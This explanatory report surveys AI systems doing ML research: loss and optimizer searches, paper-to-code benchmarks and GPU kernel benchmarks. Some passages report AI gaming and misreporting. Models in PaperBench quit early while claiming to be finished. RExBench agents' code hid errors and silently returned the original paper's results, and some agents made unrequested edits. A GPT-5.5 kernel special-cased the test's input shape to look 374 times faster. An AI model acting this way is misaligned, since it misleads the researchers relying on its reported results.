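DiscoPOP's gain on AlpacaEval, a test of single answers not used in the search, is about two points, with a standard error of about one point on each unadjusted win rate. The official DPO version of the same model, trained by other people, scored 14.7% on the length-adjusted measure, practically the same as DiscoPOP. On MT-Bench, the two DPO models differed by 0.078, almost three times DiscoPOP's lead. These held-out tasks are also a less independent test because the team picked DiscoPOP from seven finalists partly for doing well on them. DiscoPOP is probably about as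 good as DPO, and perhaps a little better at conversation.

On a third task, writing positive movie reviews, DiscoPOP earned higher rewards than DPO at low values of β, but it had trouble converging when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. The search had only used a β of 0.05, so its scores could not reveal an error in five of the seven finalists, including DiscoPOP. The code should multiply ρ by β first, so that changing β doesn't change the shape of the loss. GPT-4's code applied β in some places and not in others, or left it out entirely. The researchers corrected the formulas by hand.

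### Searches with more room

Later systems gave the model more control over training. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite five functions inside standard reinforcement learning programs for simulated robots, driving and simple games. The functions process observations, compute target values, define the losses for two networks and add a bonus for exploration. Each receives the current step and the total number of steps, and all five share a memory that lasts throughout training.

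The winning programs used these additions. The team ran the search on 17 tasks with SAC, a common algorithm for continuous control. In 16 of the 17 winners, the network that estimates future reward had a loss that limits the influence of large errors, and nine set that limit from a running average of recent errors. Many winners also changed their target values gradually during training. DiscoPOP's interface could not express a running average or a real schedule.

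RLDiscover improved on its starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 39.8% for the SAC algorithm. Much of this gain was possible because the starting programs were weak. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised the return from 5,094 to 9,054, but CleanRL, an existing open-source version of SAC, reached 11,002 without search. When Li and colleagues started from stronger programs like this one on nine tasks, the median gain was 2.6%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread between repeated runs. The most striking result, a 363-fold improvement at pushing an object, came from a starting program that scored close to zero, and it is an average of three runs with very different results.

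Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, fixed the policy network (the one that chooses actions), the optimizer and the training loop, but allowed a loss function to add its own networks. They also banned the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning, including networks that estimate future reward from their own later estimates. Even with the search confined to the loss function, one of the two best results learns to predict its environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans.

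Its best policies reached 248 on a swimming task, against 95 for PPO, but only 1,604 on a walking task, against 4,595 for SAC. These are peak scores, which the programs often failed to hold until the end of training. Results also depended heavily on the choice of language model. With the same interface, programs written by GPT-5.2 reached a combined score of 0.65 to 0.69, while those written by Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the results as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

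*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searches for optimizers written in a small special-purpose language instead of Python. The language's compiler rejects a program before training if, for example, an operation meant for matrices receives something else. When the search keeps failing, the system may add a new command to the language, but only one built from existing commands.

The best optimizer, RS-MR, modifies Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. RS-MR first rescales the rows of the matrix, and it weakens the update in blocks where the update disagrees with the current gradient. When training a language model with 1.1 billion weights, RS-MR reached a loss of 0.7984 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.8029 for Muon, 0.8984 for AdamW and 0.9201 for Lion. The improvement over Muon, the most informative comparison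 because RS-MR builds on it, is about 0.6%. RS-MR handles only the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW still trains the rest.

Other optimizer searches also stayed close to known methods. In *CliffSearch* (2026), Claude models rewrote only the optimizer in four runs. The best new optimizer in each run was a variation on Muon, and plain Adam ranked first in two runs. The search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) combined a small set of standard operations and ended with sign-based updates, like Lion's.

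### What a fixed interface gains and excludes

A narrow interface keeps most candidates runnable. In RLDiscover, about 230 of every 240 programs passed a syntax check and deduplication and went on to a first training run. In the run printed in the DiscoPOP paper, 78% of proposals ran. Si and colleagues let models change almost any part of the program and found completion rates from 42% to over 90%, depending heavily on which model wrote the code. By late 2025, a strong model could complete a larger share of ideas in an open codebase than GPT-4 had completed in a single function in 2024.

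A fixed interface also makes it easier to tell which change caused a result. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes agents that divide language-model training into components with fixed input and output formats and change one component at a time. In a test with a 1.7-billion-weight model, dropping this rule lowered the average score from 37.8 to 34.2.

In the expected-value model of the previous section, a narrow interface raises the chance of success for ideas that fit it and reduces it to zero for all others. DiscoPOP's function receives one log-probability for each whole answer, so no candidate can weight individual tokens or ask the model for fresh answers. RLDiscover's functions cannot change the order in which the main program collects data and updates its networks. With DQN, an older algorithm, only three of the five functions had any room for change, and Li and colleagues attribute the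 focus of the winning programs to this restriction rather than to discovery. None of these systems had to write a new GPU kernel, so ideas that need one are at a disadvantage.

A search confined to a loss function or an update rule could still find something important, because important discoveries can take very little code. Lion takes a few lines, and the DPO loss takes one. Yet DPO let researchers drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop that preference training had needed. If the next advance is equally short, a search confined to one function might find it with little compute and little risk from bad code.

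This is a good argument for running such searches, but DPO also shows their limit. In the older method, the loss function received answers the model had just written and their scores from a reward model. DPO instead needs pairs of answers from a fixed dataset and their probabilities under a frozen copy of the model. A search confined to the older loss function could not have found DPO, however well the machine wrote code, because that function did not receive these inputs. People first had to work out that the reward model was unnecessary and then rebuild the data loading and the training loop. GPT-4 could try to improve the new method only after this work had made it a one-line function.

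## Tests of turning a paper's idea into code

In the DiscoPOP search, people supplied the surrounding code and GPT-4 supplied the idea. Several benchmarks supply the idea too, as a published method or an expert's plan for an experiment, and grade only the code the model writes. Their scores estimate p, the chance that an implementer builds an idea correctly. Because the ideas are fixed, an ideator can't raise p by proposing easier ones.

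### Filling a gap in a paper's code

For *ResearchCodeBench*, Hua, Hua and colleagues (2025) collected 212 challenges from 20 machine learning papers from 2024 and 2025. For each challenge, they removed code that implements part of the paper's contribution and left a TODO comment in its place. The model gets the paper and the surrounding code in a single prompt and has to fill the gap. Tests written by experts then check its code against the original implementation.

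The team tried more than 30 models, and even the best correctly implemented less than 40% of the code. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey from May 2026, lists Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro as the best, at 37.3%. On a harder subset that requires more reasoning about algorithms, the best model solved 33% of the tasks on its first attempt, and there were many tasks that no family of models solved.

The models mostly got basic Python syntax right. According to Hua and colleagues, the main difficulty was making the code match the intended algorithm. An invented challenge, based on the GRPO loss, shows what such an error looks like. Suppose the file already computes the ratio of new to old probability and leaves the rest to the model:

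```
ratio = torch.exp(logp - old_logp)
# TODO: compute the clipped loss for each token
```

A model might write `loss = -torch.clamp(ratio, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * adv`, which clips the ratio but omits the min in the formula. This code runs and returns one number per token. With ε = 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5, it returns the correct loss, −2.08, for a token in a good answer with an advantage of 1.73. For a token in a poor answer with an advantage of −0.58, it returns 0.70 instead of 0.87. The gradient for that second token is zero, so training can't make it less likely, even though the answer was bad and the token has become more common. The faulty code would pass a test that used only the good answer.

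An automated research system also has to write good tests for its code, since no expert writes them for each new idea. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well models write both code and tests on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a standard way to simulate physical structures. When models wrote each function in one pass, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its submissions correct, compared with 82.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models' tests had to accept a correct program and reject every program in a set of faulty ones. Fable 5.1's tests did so only 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra's.

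These results suggest that the 2025 ResearchCodeBench scores understate how well current models can write a single function. But finite element methods are decades old and textbooks explain them thoroughly, while a research system has to implement ideas that its training data doesn't cover.

Hua and colleagues found that models scored much lower on the 13 of their 20 papers that appeared after every tested model's training data ended. The models may have seen the older papers or their code during training. The newer papers could also be harder by chance, since the groups have only seven and 13 papers. The lower scores are still the better guide to research, because new ideas are not in any training data. Models from late 2026 have probably trained on many papers from 2024 and 2025, so a high score from one of them on the same challenges would be hard to interpret.

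The team also tested the models without the paper. Larger and more capable models improved more when they had the paper, which suggests that they were using its description and not just remembering code.

### Adding an experiment to existing code

ResearchCodeBench shows the model exactly where the new code belongs, but in most research the programmer has to find the right places first. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with 12 extensions of published papers, mostly about language models. An agent gets the paper, its code and an expert's instructions for a further experiment, and returns a set of edits.

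The experts wrote their own solution to each extension and kept it private so that no model could learn it in training. An attempt succeeds only if the edited program's final numbers match those from the expert's program. Where results vary from run to run, they must fall within two standard deviations of the average from five runs of that program. The agents could not run Python while they worked, which makes the test harder than ordinary research programming.

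One extension builds on WinoDict, a study of whether language models can learn a made-up word from a definition in the prompt. The model has to work out what a pronoun refers to in a sentence that uses the word. The extension tests whether a new meaning for an existing English word is harder to learn, and whether the word's frequency matters. The agent had to change the program that creates the sentences to draw real words from given frequency groups and insert each in the correct grammatical form. Code by Claude 4.5 Opus ran in all five attempts but produced the right numbers in only two.

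In the original comparison of 12 agents, the best one, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded in 33% of its attempts across all tasks. The April 2026 version of the paper adds Claude 4.5 Opus, at 42%. Hints about which file to edit or where to find information raised its success rate to 62%. When the agent also received step-by-step instructions, the rate was only 50%. There were so few tasks that the difference between 62% and 50% may be chance, but much of the difficulty seems to have been finding things in an unfamiliar codebase.

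Few of the extensions change how a model trains. In one, the agent had to retrain a model without early stopping, which ends training once results on held-out data stop improving. Without hints, Claude 4.5 Opus did this correctly in all five attempts, but it never succeeded at training a small distilled model to categorize annotations or at fitting a regression that weights an AI grader's answers.

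Across the agents, success was less likely when the expert's solution changed more lines of code. The size of the codebase and the number of citations to the paper made no significant difference. This supports the assumption in the expected-value model above that p falls as ideas become more complex, though 12 tasks are a small sample.

### Building from a description alone

In *MLAlgo-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models no code to start from. They first tried to use real papers, but most were too abstract and left out implementation details, and no model implemented one successfully. They then switched to 121 well-described algorithms. Of these, 66 came from scikit-learn, a standard library of mostly older methods, and 55 came from LabML, a teaching site whose deep learning examples include Transformer variants and optimizers.

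The evaluation program trains the generated version and a reference version on the same data. The generated version passes if it runs and performs about as well as the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest pass rate, 48.8%. On a second set of 97 data science competitions, where the models had to follow the solution sketch of a top-five competitor, its pass rate was 21.6%. For all three commercial models tested, the programs that passed took longer on average than the reference code.

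Models did better on ResearchCodeBench, where they also worked from papers but had the surrounding code, than in the failed attempt with real papers. Some of the difference comes from newer models, but the surrounding code also supplies much of what a paper leaves out, such as array names and shapes and how the data is passed in.

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents had to replicate 20 entire papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference without looking at the authors' code. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric, and together the rubrics break the work into 8,316 requirements. Some concern the code, others whether an experiment ran, and others whether its result agrees with the paper. Each submission runs on a fresh machine before a language model grades it on each requirement.

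Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, the best result in the main comparison. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. People who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% on the same three after 48 hours of work, counting their best of three attempts at each paper.

Much of this failure came from stopping early rather than from poor programming. Most of the models often quit, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The programs that agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. When the team stopped o1 from ending its work early and prompted it to proceed in small steps, its score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%.

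### Code that runs but does something else

As models improve, fewer of their programs crash, and silent errors, where the code runs but gives a wrong answer, can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. In RExBench, Edwards and colleagues counted 6 silent errors by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 by the same agent using the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because only code that runs can have a silent error. Claude 4.5 Opus still had the problem. Its code ran in 70% of attempts and was right in 42%, so more than a quarter of its attempts ran and gave a wrong answer.

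Some of these errors would seriously mislead a research system. In one task, two agents misused a library that handles the grammatical structure of sentences. The library raised an error, but the agents' code caught it and returned the original paper's version of the sentence structure. In another case, GPT-5 misread a library's output, and its code substituted a default value of zero. The final numbers were then identical to those in the original paper. Someone who looked only at the results would conclude that the new idea makes no difference, even though the program had never tried it.

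Edwards and colleagues examined the silent errors of the two best agents. Mistakes in logic were about twice as common as wrong values, such as an incorrect setting or file path. Sixteen errors needed only a small local fix, four were of medium difficulty, and four required broader revision. But the experts who had written the solutions could not always trace what had gone wrong. Many of the harder cases came from unrequested edits.

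In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such departures in code for whole papers. They broke 30 conference papers from 2025 into 1,491 requirements that a reader can check in the code, such as a setting, a formula or the order of two steps. GPT-5.5 read each generated program and scored every requirement from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed with a human's in about 87% of the 200 cases the team checked.

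The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, a tool that plans and analyzes a paper before writing code, averaged only 0.301. The agents attempted most requirements but implemented them incorrectly. They did best on single numbers, which they could copy from the paper, and worse on formulas and algorithm steps. They did worst on experimental protocols, where one requirement may involve a whole dataset or a baseline method.

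Hu and colleagues also compared a minimal agent with OpenHands, a framework built around running code and responding to errors. With the two stronger models, OpenHands raised the average score by 0.014 or less. This is good evidence that most of the remaining mistakes are in which method the code implements, since a program that implements the wrong method can still run without producing an error message.

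### Old scores and new ones

Most of these scores come from models that are now out of date:

| Test | How it grades the code | Best main result | Model and its year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAlgo-Bench, algorithms | Trains it and compares performance | 48.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
| PaperBench, full version | Runs it and checks a rubric | 21.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
| ResearchCodeBench | Runs tests on the missing piece | 37.3% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 2025 |
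| RExBench, without hints | Compares final numbers with an expert's | 42% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 2025 |
| SA-Bench | Reads it without running it | 30.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Reads it without running it | 93.0% | Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 |

The first four results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much better at programming. PaperBench Code-Dev is largely solved. In this cheaper variant of PaperBench, the judge grades only the code requirements, and nobody runs the program. Starace and colleagues reported 43.4% for o1 in 2025. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5.

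The 2026 scores came from a different judge, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2025 score. But Qwen's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored only 64.8% in the same 2026 comparison, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. Memorization could also have contributed to the improvement, because the original code for almost all of the papers is online. Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might have learned it in training.

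A high score on Code-Dev doesn't guarantee a high score on full PaperBench. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, so the code score accounted for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues note that fully establishing whether code is correct isn't feasible without running it.

SA-Bench also has a model read the code, yet its best score is less than a third of the best on Code-Dev. This may be partly because SA-Bench uses newer papers and tested neither Qwen3.8-Max nor any of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It may also be stricter about details. Running the same current models on both tests with the same judge could help explain the gap. Until then, 93% should not be read as the share of a new paper's details that a model gets right.

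*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) provides the most recent evidence on replication that includes running the experiments. It covers 93 tasks from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra did best in October 2026, meeting 59% of the weighted requirements on average. It passed the 90% mark, which counts as a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. The results show that even a very strong model can complete most of a project and still fail to reproduce its main results. They do not measure how well GPT-6 Astra would replicate a paper on training, because the tasks go well beyond machine learning.

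### What a published idea leaves out

Researchers had already written working code for every method in ResearchCodeBench and PaperBench. Ideas that researchers couldn't get to work rarely became papers, so the benchmarks contain few of them. An AI research system's ideas haven't been filtered this way, so some may be impossible to build as described, and the implementer has to find this out.

Published ideas are also described more clearly than new ones, because by the time researchers write a paper, they have chosen the settings, resolved the ambiguities and written down the formula. RExBench's instructions are even clearer, because several people revised them to remove anything confusing. Edwards and colleagues contrast them with a real supervisor's suggestion, "How about we try X this time?", which leaves the student to work out by trial and error what X should be.

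Passing a local test also doesn't show that the code will train a good model. It shows only that the new code matches the original on the test's inputs, which are usually small and well behaved. In the GRPO example, code that matches the loss formula exactly would pass a test with ratios near 1 but could still fail in a long training run. There, the logarithm of the new probability might exceed that of the old one by 12 for some token, making the ratio about 163,000. The largest number that the common 16-bit format fp16 can hold is 65,504, so the loss would become infinite. MLAlgo-Bench and RExBench come closer to real research because they run the whole experiment, but they can do so only because an expert's program provides the right answer.

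The experiments are small, too. RExBench limits the expert's solution to 12 hours on one GPU, and PaperBench gives each agent a single GPU. Neither requires a model to change how training is divided among many chips. They also don't measure whether a model can write a fast kernel, though other benchmarks do.

Finally, all but one of these tests give the model a fixed list of ideas to implement. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) instead removes the paper's method and leaves the agent to find its own. A fixed list makes the other tests a cleaner measure of coding than a research system's completion rate, but it also hides any tendency to avoid difficult ideas.

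## Tests of writing fast GPU kernels

Kernel benchmarks give a model working PyTorch code and require it to write a kernel that produces the same output in less time. This is the step where the researcher with the slow attention prototype got stuck.

### The hardware limit

Every chip has a fastest possible time for an operation. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate it as

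$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, because each number in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number, so the arithmetic takes at least 139 microseconds. The kernel also has to read two matrices and write one, which is about 101 million bytes in total. At the H100's peak of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes at least 30 microseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the hardware limit is the larger figure, 139 microseconds.

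A simple kernel is much slower than this. Each thread computes one number of the result by reading a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other. Together the threads request 275 GB. If all of it came from main memory, the job would take 82 milliseconds, almost 600 times the limit.

The remedy is tiling, which relies on the GPU's different kinds of memory. Main memory is large and slow. The whole chip shares a faster cache, each block of threads has a small and much faster shared memory, and each thread has a few registers. In a tiled kernel, a block of threads copies a small piece of each matrix into shared memory and uses every number many times before fetching the next pieces. If each block computes a square of 128 by 128 results, the traffic falls by a factor of 128, to 2.1 GB, which takes 0.64 milliseconds to move. That time is still more than four times the limit, so neighboring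 blocks must also work in an order that lets them reuse each other's data from the cache.

Threads that share a tile have to synchronize. A thread that starts multiplying before its neighbors have finished loading will use the wrong numbers, but if every thread waits at every step, much of the chip is idle. Fast kernels load the next tile while they calculate with the current one. They also use tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices and supply nearly all of the 989 trillion operations. Tensor cores accept data only in particular layouts.

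Fusion saves time by combining operations into one kernel. If a multiplication is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a separate ReLU kernel has to read and write the whole result. This takes at least 20 microseconds, even though the arithmetic is trivial. Applying the ReLU in the multiplication kernel before it writes the result avoids this extra time.

The best kernel design also depends on the chip. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the first FlashAttention kernel appeared five years after the Transformer, and experts took two years after the release of Nvidia's Hopper chips to adapt the kernel to them.

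### KernelBench

KernelBench, from February 2025, has three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 complete networks, such as AlexNet. Its measure is

$$\mathrm{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and its speedup exceeds } p\big),$$

where N is the number of tasks, 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's. If 60 of 100 kernels are correct and 20 of those are also faster than PyTorch, fast₀ is 60% and fast₁ is 20%.

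In the first tests, every model beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks overall when given one attempt at each. The best, DeepSeek-R1, beat it on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences and 2% of the networks. Models that reasoned at length wrote fewer kernels that crashed, but all the models had similar trouble producing the right output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence found no kernel that used tensor cores successfully. One likely reason is that CUDA made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of code used to train language models.

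Feedback helped a great deal. After ten rounds with error messages and timing data, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 43%, 72% and 18% of the tasks in the three levels, or about half of all tasks. Repeated attempts without feedback helped less consistently across tasks. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 4% to 37% on the sequences, but it wrote no correct kernel for any of 34 convolution tasks.

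These scores are now out of date, and PyTorch was never a very demanding baseline. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that a kernel at the hardware limit would run 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch on KernelBench's single operations, 21.6 times as fast on its sequences of operations and 54.6 times as fast on its networks.

### A more realistic baseline

By 2026, models seemed to beat PyTorch regularly on KernelBench. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a project of Meta and Stanford, checked whether they did by changing the test in three ways.

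It first made PyTorch faster by turning on TF32, a mode that lets recent Nvidia chips multiply 32-bit matrices on their tensor cores, at slightly lower precision and up to eight times the speed. KernelBench had left TF32 off, so a kernel could look impressive just by using it.

The team also tested the kernels on more varied inputs. KernelBench's inputs were mostly random numbers between 0 and 1, and the new test added the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Without negative inputs, a test can miss errors like the one in GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. The kernel checked whether the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, but it gave wrong answers for negative numbers.

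Finally, the team measured peak memory use. A kernel that needs more memory may force a researcher to train on smaller batches. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch.

Zhang and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task, without feedback, and kept the fastest correct kernel. GPT-5.5 did best. It wrote a correct kernel for 99% of both the single operations and the sequences, and for 96% of the networks. Its average speedup was 1.43 under the old rules but 0.88 under the new ones, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, though it still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. The average is a geometric mean, in which a kernel twice as fast and a kernel half as fast cancel out.

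On the sequences, the faster baseline caused almost all of the drop, lowering the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. They had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. The faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

The new baseline may be unfair to the models. It speeds up PyTorch but leaves the generated kernels as they were, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this penalizes kernels that leave the matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library. Such a kernel presumably runs in the slow mode unless its own code turns on TF32. One of GPT-5.5's kernels fused the four steps after a matrix multiplication and ran at 0.21 times the baseline's speed. Zhang and colleagues say that fusing those steps saves little because the multiplication takes most of the time, but that would hardly explain why the kernel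 was almost five times slower than PyTorch. Running the multiplication without TF32 seems a more likely cause.

A second run in BF16 avoids this problem, because PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default in that format. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 0.90 on single operations, 1.63 on sequences and 1.12 on networks, although it was correct less often (82% to 93% of tasks). These results are probably the better guide to research on large models, which mostly run in BF16 or smaller formats. They suggest that GPT-5.5 could gain speed by fusing operations but usually could not beat the expert kernels behind single PyTorch operations. Even the 1.63 may somewhat overstate the gain, since the comparison was with PyTorch's ordinary mode, not its compiler, which fuses many operations automatically.

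### Which kernels are hard

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of writing Triton kernels with language models on 176 tasks in 15 categories. The best system was correct on 30.7% of the tasks. The models are older than GPT-5.5 or of unstated version, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the pattern across categories is still informative.

The type of task predicted correctness nearly three times as well as the choice of system. Success was highest for loss functions, at over 80%. The average success rate across four systems was 40% for basic mathematics, 15% for matrix multiplication and 11% for fused operations. No system solved any of the quantization tasks, which require storing numbers in very few bits and rescaling them during the calculation. Simple measures of code complexity predicted failure only weakly.

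In the easy tasks each thread works alone, while in the hard ones many threads have to follow the same convention about the data. One generated kernel was supposed to take the exponential of every number in a list and average the results. As in the list-adding kernel from KernelBench, the last block had more threads than numbers, and the kernel filled the empty places with zeros. It took exponentials before adding, so each of these zeros became a one instead of leaving the sum unchanged. With 1,000 numbers in blocks of 256, the 24 empty places would add 24 to the total. The code also has a synchronization fault, because one block sets the total to zero when other blocks may already have added their share.

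Feedback made more kernels correct but did not make them faster. In three rounds, one system's share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup of its correct kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Much of this fall occurred because the average came to include newly correct kernels, and those added in the second round averaged only 1.16. But the edits also mostly repaired errors, and few changed a kernel's design. A correct but slow kernel produces no error message to show what is wrong, as a faulty one does. In all, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch.

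### Long searches against the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench, which Nvidia released in 2026, measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues took its 235 problems from 124 AI models for language, images, audio and video. The set has 94 single operations, 82 fused blocks such as a whole Transformer layer, 33 problems in low-precision formats, and 26 operations from FlashInfer, a library for running language models. The kernels run on Nvidia's B200 chip, and many libraries don't yet use its newest features.

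A kernel's score is

$$S=\frac{T_b-T_{SOL}}{(T_k-T_{SOL})+(T_b-T_{SOL})},$$

where T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the baseline's time and T_SOL the hardware limit ("SOL" stands for "speed of light"). A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 60 scores 0.83. Lin and colleagues chose this measure because speedup over PyTorch says almost nothing about the room left for improvement. Some of their kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the limit.

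The best results on this benchmark come from systems that search for a long time. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon built from Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, a controller agent reads an archive of all the correct kernels found so far. It picks one to improve, or asks for a new design, and gives each of several other agents one direction to try. These agents write, compile and time their kernels on a B200, and separate programs check the output. Over a thousand agents worked at once. The agents started from the PyTorch definitions and never saw their official scores.

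On November 11, 2026, the system ranked first on the three public leaderboards it had entered, which cover 209 problems. On average its kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the baseline, with a median of 3.78, so a few extreme results don't explain the average. The speedup was 4.04 on single operations, 3.62 on fused blocks and 9.19 on low-precision problems. The benchmark's site accepted a kernel as correct for all 235 problems. The tasks differ from those in KernelBenchX, but the system succeeded on all 33 low-precision problems, which suggests that quantization is no longer the barrier it was for older models.

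The average scores on the three leaderboards were 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. A kernel with a score of 0.82 has removed about 78% of the baseline's excess time over the hardware limit. The weakest results were on plain matrix multiplication and complete layers. Two kernels were slower than the baseline. One ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed, partly because a code review had rejected a version that fell back on a library. The other, for problem L1/030, ran at 0.96 times the baseline's speed. Yet *KernelArc* (2026) reports that a smaller search, by several agents using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had beaten the baseline on L1/030 with a score of 0.546. A single agent had stalled at 0.441.

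The archive lets the search build on slow kernels to reach faster ones. On one problem, a low-precision Transformer layer, the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when the controller ordered a new attention design for Blackwell, the B200's chip generation. The first version reached only 1.52 times the baseline. The next agent found that the threads were running out of registers, and reached 7.10. Another agent then put the new attention design into the best kernel so far, raising its speedup from 12.93 to 13.97. Descendants of that kernel eventually reached 27.36. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the new design, although the best kernel that didn't descend from it reached 24.87. On 75 of the 235 problems, the final kernel descended from one that was at least 10% slower than the best available at the time.

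### From 0.88 to 4.40

When GPT-5.5 gets a single attempt at writing a kernel, the result is slower than PyTorch. In Amazon's search, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote kernels that were more than four times as fast as a PyTorch baseline. The two tests used different models, tasks and baselines, so we can't tell exactly how much each cause contributes to the difference, but other results show which causes matter most.

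*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Claude Fable 5.1 plans a kernel's design and Claude Opus 5 writes the code. A related team used a much simpler method in *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They gave a single agent a short prompt that told it to measure an existing kernel and then write one at least 1.2 times as fast without looking at the existing kernel's code.

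| Kernels | Attempts | Compared with | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on KernelBench | Best of 5, no feedback | PyTorch, TF32 off | 1.43 |
| The same, verified | Best of 5, no feedback | PyTorch, TF32 on | 0.88 |
| CompoundingKernel, 209 problems | Long search | PyTorch code optimized by agents | 4.40 |
| ForgeKernel, 26 problems | Long search | PyTorch code optimized by agents | 5.54 |
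| ForgeKernel, 22 configurations | Long search | Expert kernels | 1.02 |

The baseline in SOL-ExecBench is PyTorch code that Nvidia's agents had already optimized. Qu and colleagues estimate that it runs about 2.1 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler, so the high figure doesn't simply reflect unoptimized code. But the agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so the baseline contains no custom kernels. Where PyTorch has no good kernel for an operation, any competent custom kernel can be much faster. This is probably why the largest gains are in the newest low-precision formats.

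The agents' advantage nearly disappears when they are compared with kernels that experts wrote by hand. ForgeKernel's speedup was 5.54 over the SOL-ExecBench baseline but only 1.6% over expert libraries. It matched or beat the expert kernel in 18 of 22 configurations. The two comparisons used different operations, which may explain some of the gap. Still, 1.6% is the better estimate of how these agents compare with skilled kernel programmers on operations that the programmers have already optimized. *FastKernels* (2026) introduces a benchmark that similarly uses the kernels in production software as its baseline.

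Search accounts for much of the rest. Qu and colleagues report that after the first correct kernel, the score on a problem rose by a median of 0.27 for single operations and 0.39 for fused blocks. The final average scores were 0.893 and 0.899. Subtracting gives starting scores of very roughly 0.62 and 0.51, where 0.5 means the speed of the baseline. This calculation mixes medians with averages, and Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed than the official ones. Even so, the results suggest that the first working kernel for a fused block was typically about as fast as the baseline, and that search produced most of the later speedup.

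The first 2% of the kernels tested produced 81% of the total gain in score. The rest of the search mattered for leaderboard ranks, but a researcher who only needs a reasonably fast layer could stop much sooner.

How the search is organized seems to matter less than the number of correct attempts. In a 24-hour comparison on 38 problems, the language-model controller beat a conventional search program on 35, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. Forcing the agents to read reference material on kernel programming did not measurably improve the results.

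JustGoal supports this. Its agent, which mostly ran on Claude Fable 5.1, wrote its own tests and timing code and beat the best open-source library on eight of ten operations. When the same model worked inside a specialized system for writing kernels, its kernels ran at 0.95 times the speed of the JustGoal agent's on tasks with one fixed input size. The specialized system did help when a kernel had to handle many input sizes.

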